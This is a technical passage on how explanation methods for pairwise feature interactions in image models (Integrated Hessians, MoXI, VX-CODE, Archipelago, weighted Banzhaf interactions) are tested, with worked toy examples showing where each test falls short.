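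They ran the test with five functions and retrained five times at each step. They report in the main text that Integrated Hessians beat all existing methods, but in their appendix a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, a weighted average of second differences over all contexts, did just as well. Integrated Hessians had a clearer advantage in speed. The researchers estimated that the sampled index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each.

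They also compared pair scores directly with the known terms, using five features and all ten pairs. When the terms were products, the rank correlation on individual inputs was 0.991 for Integrated Hessians and 0.992 for the exact Shapley index, but only 0.008 for the plain second derivative at the input. When the terms were maxima and minima, the correlations fell to 0.313 for Integrated Hessians and 0.271 for the Shapley index.

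Part of this fall may occur because the comparison counts the whole maximum of x₁ and x₂ as the true interaction. The maximum equals (x₁ + x₂)/2 + |x₁ − x₂|/2, and the first term is additive, so a method that correctly assigns that term to the single features scores lower. The noise test has the same problem. Of its five functions, only the product is zero whenever one of its features is zero. For the other four, the noise removes single-feature effects along with the interaction, which the test was designed to avoid.

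The method doesn't carry over to photographs because a photograph's label is a word such as "dog", not a sum of known terms. To add noise to the joint contribution of the eye and ear, a tester would need to know its size, which is what the explanation is supposed to measure. The simulation also requires a network that has learned the known formula almost perfectly. A photograph classifier can reach the right label without using the intended features, as one did in the AttributionLab experiments.

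The simulated features are independent, so any combination of values is an ordinary input. The features also have no neighbours, shared units or edges. The noise test can therefore show that a method computes interactions correctly for a known function, but not that its pair scores are right for a particular convolutional network.

### Matching objects in image search

Hamilton and colleagues tested pair scores on real photographs, but each pair spanned two images. In image search, a network turns each picture into a feature vector, and the search engine compares the vectors by cosine similarity, which depends only on their directions. A pair score links a location in the query to a location in the retrieved image, such as a dog in one park and a dog in another.

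They selected pairs of photographs that contain the same kind of object and started from the object's true outline in one photograph. They used the pair scores to project this outline onto the other photograph, where they kept as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the second object covered. Then they hid the rest and measured the similarity of what remained. With ResNet-50 features, the similarity ranged from 0.74 to 0.77 across six explanation methods on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, and from 0.73 to 0.78 on MS-COCO.

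Hamilton and colleagues call this second-order faithfulness and describe it as a measure of the interaction between two features. Write s(q, r) for the similarity when only the query object q and its match r are visible, and ∅ for an image with everything hidden. The interaction between the two objects would be

s(q, r) − s(q, ∅) − s(∅, r) + s(∅, ∅).

The test reports only s(q, r), so it measures the two objects' joint content, including what each object contributes without the other and any similarity two hidden images already have. The paper's formula for the pair scores does contain all four terms when the network averages its features over the image and compares them by a plain product. If hidden regions also had features of zero in that case, the last three terms would vanish and the test would measure the interaction.

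With cosine similarity and a blurred background, the other terms don't vanish. Suppose the blurred background gives both images the features (3, 3), the query object adds (2, 0), and the supposed match adds (0, 2). The objects have no feature in common, but the images have features (5, 3) and (3, 5), and the blur they share gives them a high similarity of 30/34, or 0.88. The second difference is 0.88 − 0.97 − 0.97 + 1, or about −0.06.

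The test also seems to separate methods poorly. In the published results on Pascal VOC with ResNet-50, a sliding-window method and a method that works on the network's last feature maps both scored 0.74. But the regions they selected overlapped the true object by 0.55 for the sliding window and 0.69 for the other method, where 1 is a perfect match. The results don't include randomly chosen regions for comparison, so we can't tell how far 0.74 is above chance.

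The scores and the test also measure different things. Several of the tested methods estimate Shapley–Taylor indices, which divide the dividend of every larger set equally among the pairs inside it. In the five-pixel network with the ReLU, pixels 2 and 3 belong to two triples and get 1/3 from each, so their index is 2/3. The index is 1/3 for pixels 1 and 2, and 0 for pixels 1 and 5. But if only one pair is visible, the output is 0 for all ten pairs, so a test that shows a pair alone would rate them all the same even though their correct indices differ. This problem affects whole objects less than single pixels, because sets of pixels that lie inside the two objects stay visible. The test still misses any effect that either object has in combination with its surroundings.

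### Building up an image patch by patch

Two related methods look for interactions within a single image. MoXI, which Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, presented at CVPR in 2024, starts with an empty image and always adds the patch that raises the output most. The reason this takes interactions into account is a simple identity. For two patches i and j,

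f(ij) − f(∅) = [f(i) − f(∅)] + [f(j) − f(∅)] + their second difference in the empty image.

Once patch i is in place, the patch j that gives the highest joint output also has the highest sum of single effect and interaction, so MoXI doesn't have to compute the interaction separately. With 196 patches, a complete run takes 19,306 evaluations of the network, whereas exact Shapley values would require evaluating every subset of patches.

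MoXI's deletion version starts with the intact photograph and removes the patch whose loss lowers the output most. The same reasoning gives the second difference in the intact image. The insertion and deletion versions can select different regions of the same photograph. For a picture of a duck on the sea, insertion selected patches from both the duck and the water, while deletion selected only the duck.

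Sumiyasu and colleagues also devised a task in which the interactions are known. Each image contains four handwritten digits, and the label is the sum of the different digits, so the label for 7, 7, 3 and 1 is 11. Each 7 is worth 7 alone, but the second adds nothing to the first, so their second difference is 7 − 7 − 7 + 0 = −7. A ranking by single effects would show both 7s before the 3, while MoXI would show one 7 and then the 3. When two or three of the four digits were visible, the network was more accurate if MoXI had chosen them than if they were chosen by single effects or Shapley values.

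The digit task comes closer than the simulated labels to providing an image with a known answer, but it tests which group of digits MoXI selects, not the value of any pair score. The digits are also in separate quarters of the image, which largely avoids the problem of neighbouring regions.

Shown only the top 4 per cent of patches selected by MoXI, a small vision transformer recognised 90 per cent of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, compared with 25 per cent for sampled Shapley values and 2 per cent for Grad-CAM. MoXI has an advantage in this insertion test because it selects each patch by the same rise in output that the test measures. Zhang and McMillan's optimised masks share this advantage. However, the transformer could drop the hidden patches instead of filling them in.

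### Measuring pairs in a detector

*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) extended the search to detectors, which draw a box around each object and name its class. Its method, VX-CODE, can add several patches at each step, which matters if patches affect the output only in groups. In the five-pixel network, a search that adds one pixel at a time gets an output of 0 for every first pixel and every pair it tries, so its first two choices are arbitrary. A search that adds three at a time finds a working triple in its first step.

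On photographs, the larger groups made little difference. With DETR, a detector that combines a ResNet-50 with a transformer, the insertion score was 0.904 with one patch per step and 0.909 with three. Trying all groups is slow, and one explanation took 768 seconds with two patches per step. Considering only the 30 best single patches, and only in the early steps, reduced the time to 96 seconds, but this shortcut could discard a patch that has no effect alone but a large effect in a group.

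Yamauchi and colleagues then measured pairs directly, using 300 objects that DETR had found in MS-COCO photographs. For each object, they took the five highest-ranked patches from each explanation method and computed the second difference in an empty image for all ten pairs. The average was 0.051 for VX-CODE, 0.031 for the next best method and 0.007 for Grad-CAM, on an output that runs from 0 to 1. They conclude that VX-CODE tends to select patches with stronger collective effects.

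This calculation subtracts the single effects, so it measures an interaction, whereas the image-search test measured joint content. But it doesn't test whether an explanation is correct. A correct explanation of an additive network would score 0, and a higher score would be an error. The methods in the comparison also score only single patches, so there are no pair scores to check. VX-CODE has an advantage too, because it selects patches by their joint output in nearly empty images, and the comparison uses the same context.

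The size of the numbers is also hard to interpret. Yamauchi and colleagues note that the output barely changes when only a few patches are visible, which would keep most second differences near 0. They also average signed values, so a cooperating pair can cancel a redundant one.

Some of the interaction may come from how they score a detection. They multiply the overlap between the new and original boxes by the agreement between the two class predictions, and take the highest result among all the proposed boxes. Suppose one patch raises only the overlap, from 0.2 to 0.8, and another raises only the class agreement, from 0.5 to 1. The score is 0.1 with neither patch, 0.4 with just the first, 0.2 with just the second, and 0.8 with both. The second difference is 0.3, even though each patch affects only its own part of the prediction.

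Better evidence comes from a detector trained to rely on two regions together. Yamauchi and colleagues trained DETR on a set of photographs, 70 per cent of which had a square marker just outside the upper right corner of the object's box. The other 30 per cent had no annotations, so the detector learned to treat their objects as background. On test images without the marker, its precision fell from 83 to 35 per cent. It evidently relied on the object and the marker together, though not completely.

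VX-CODE highlighted both regions, while Grad-CAM++ and D-RISE mostly highlighted the marker. For aeroplanes, VX-CODE had an insertion score of 0.891 and D-RISE 0.680. In the deletion test, where lower is better, D-RISE did better, with 0.014 against 0.034. If an output needs two things, removing either one destroys it, so a deletion test doesn't penalise an explanation for missing the other.

### Archipelago's two contexts

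Tsang and colleagues' Archipelago method averages the squared second differences from the intact and the empty image. VX-CODE's comparison uses only the empty image and keeps the sign of the second difference.

Two small units illustrate the difference. Let a, b and c be three patches, each 1 if visible and 0 if masked. For ReLU(a + b + c − 1), the second difference of a and b is 1 in the empty image (c = 0) and 0 in the intact one (c = 1). For ReLU(a + b + c − 2), the values are reversed. Yamauchi and colleagues' calculation would find an interaction in the first unit and none in the second. Archipelago detects the interaction in both units and scores each 0.5, but the score doesn't show whether c strengthens or weakens the interaction, or whether a and b cooperate or duplicate each other.

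After grouping features that interact, Archipelago scores each group by the model's output with only that group visible, minus its output for the empty image. This score is again the group's joint content. Testing it by showing the group alone would repeat the calculation that produced it, just as a single-patch removal test repeats the calculation behind an occlusion explanation.

### Images and captions

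Models such as CLIP score how well a caption fits an image. They process the two inputs separately and compare the results at the end, so a pair score can link an image patch to a caption word. Conditional deletion tests these scores by masking parts of one input and leaving the other intact. For example, the tester can remove the highest-scoring patches, keep the full caption, and measure how the similarity changes.

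Altering only the picture or only the caption keeps the other input natural, and a mask on the picture can't disturb how the model processes the caption. But the drop in similarity from removing a patch combines that patch's interactions with all the words. Suppose a picture consists of a dog and a ball, the caption contains "dog" and "ball", and the similarity is 2, with 1 from the dog paired with "dog" and 1 from the ball paired with "ball". A faulty explanation that links the dog to "ball" and the ball to "dog" still correctly predicts that masking the dog or deleting the word "dog" lowers the similarity by 1.

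The tester has to change both inputs to expose the error. Removing the dog from the photograph and the word "ball" from the caption lowers the similarity by 2, because only the ball and the word "dog" remain, but the faulty explanation predicts a fall of 1. The tester can also shorten the caption to "dog" and then delete patches. This is again a choice of context, but a one-word caption is a more ordinary input than a photograph with one visible patch.

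Even then, conditional deletion can't isolate a link between one patch and one word if several patches interact. Cosine similarity alone makes patches interact, because each patch changes the norm of the feature vector, and the other patches' contributions are divided by that norm.

### Random masks and the choice of p

A method introduced in 2025 for models of this kind uses weighted Banzhaf interactions, which average over many contexts. Each patch or word other than the tested pair is visible with probability p, independently of the rest, and the interaction is the average second difference. In terms of dividends,

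weighted Banzhaf interaction of i and j = the sum of p^(|S| − 2) · d(S) over all sets S that contain both,

where |S| is the number of members of the set. The pair's own dividend counts in full. A triple's dividend is multiplied by p, because the third member is visible only a fraction p of the time. At p = 0 the formula gives the second difference in the empty image, and at p = 1 the one in the intact image. For pixels 2 and 3 of the five-pixel network with the ReLU, which share two triples, it gives 2p.

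The corresponding test, p-faithfulness, uses the same random masks. The explanation's prediction for each mask is the sum of a constant, the scores of all visible parts and the scores of all visible pairs. The test measures how well these predictions match the actual outputs, averaged over the masks. It doesn't depend on a single deletion order, and it tests single and pair scores together. The result still depends on p, as the following figures for 196 patches show.

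| p | Patches visible on average | Weight of a triple | Weight of a set of ten | Masks that hide both members of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.1 | almost 0 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 98 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 176 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 194 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.01% |

A low p isolates the pair but removes almost all of the photograph, while a high p keeps the photograph nearly intact but includes most of the larger sets. Middle values also cause problems for a convolutional network. At p = 0.5, ResNet-50's crossword errors would return, and the test would often measure how well an explanation predicts the network's response to the mask. The average interactions that Deng and colleagues measured were also weakest in this range.

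Another disadvantage of a high p is that one badly wrong pair score hardly lowers p-faithfulness when most of the image is visible, so a good result may mainly reflect correct single scores. After the single scores have accounted for as much of the pair's effect as they can, a pair score of 1 adds p²(1 − p)² to the variance of the output, while a single score of 1 adds p(1 − p). These are 0.063 and 0.25 at p = 0.5, and 0.008 and 0.09 at p = 0.9.

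### An eye, an ear and the cheek between them

Suppose an eye, an ear and a cheek occupy three adjacent patches, a, b and c, each equal to 1 if visible and 0 if masked. A convolutional network computes the "dog" logit as

f = a + b + ReLU(a + b − 1) + 3·ReLU(a + b + c − 2).

The eye and the ear contribute 1 each, their combination adds 1, and the combination of all three patches adds 3. The output is 6 with everything visible, 3 with only the eye and the ear visible, and 1 when only one of those two is visible, with or without the cheek. The comparison network is the same except that it lacks the last unit, which combines all three patches, so the cheek shares no unit with the other two.

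| What the tester measures for the eye and the ear | Cheek shares a unit | Cheek shares none |
|---|---|---|
| Drop from masking both | 6 | 3 |
| Drop from masking the eye and keeping the rest, as in conditional deletion | 5 | 2 |
| Output with only the two visible, as in the image-search test | 3 | 3 |
| Second difference in the intact image, as in MoXI's deletion version | 4 | 1 |
| Second difference in the empty image, as in the VX-CODE comparison | 1 | 1 |
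| Archipelago's average of the two squares | 8.5 | 1 |
| Weighted Banzhaf interaction, p = 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Weighted Banzhaf interaction, p = 0.9 | 3.7 | 1 |

The table has no row for label noise because nobody can add noise to only the part of the label "dog" that comes from an eye and an ear. The first three rows include what the eye or the ear contributes alone, so they would overstate the interaction even without the cheek. The other five rows all give 1 when the cheek shares no unit. They disagree in the middle column only because each counts the three-patch combination differently.

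Integrated Hessians, with a very sharp SoftPlus, would score the eye-ear pair at 0.44 in each order if the cheek shares a unit and 0.17 if it doesn't. Neither value matches any row, so a tester could compare only the rankings of several pairs, and these can differ from row to row.

Measuring at two values of p would reveal the cheek's influence here. The weighted Banzhaf interaction is 1 + 3p, so the results at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9 determine the pair's own coefficient, 1, and the triple's, 3, without an empty image. In a photograph with 196 patches, sets of every size can contribute, so the straight line becomes a curve with up to 195 unknown coefficients. The tester would have to extrapolate that curve from lightly masked images to an empty one, and the mask would add a different artefact at each value of p.
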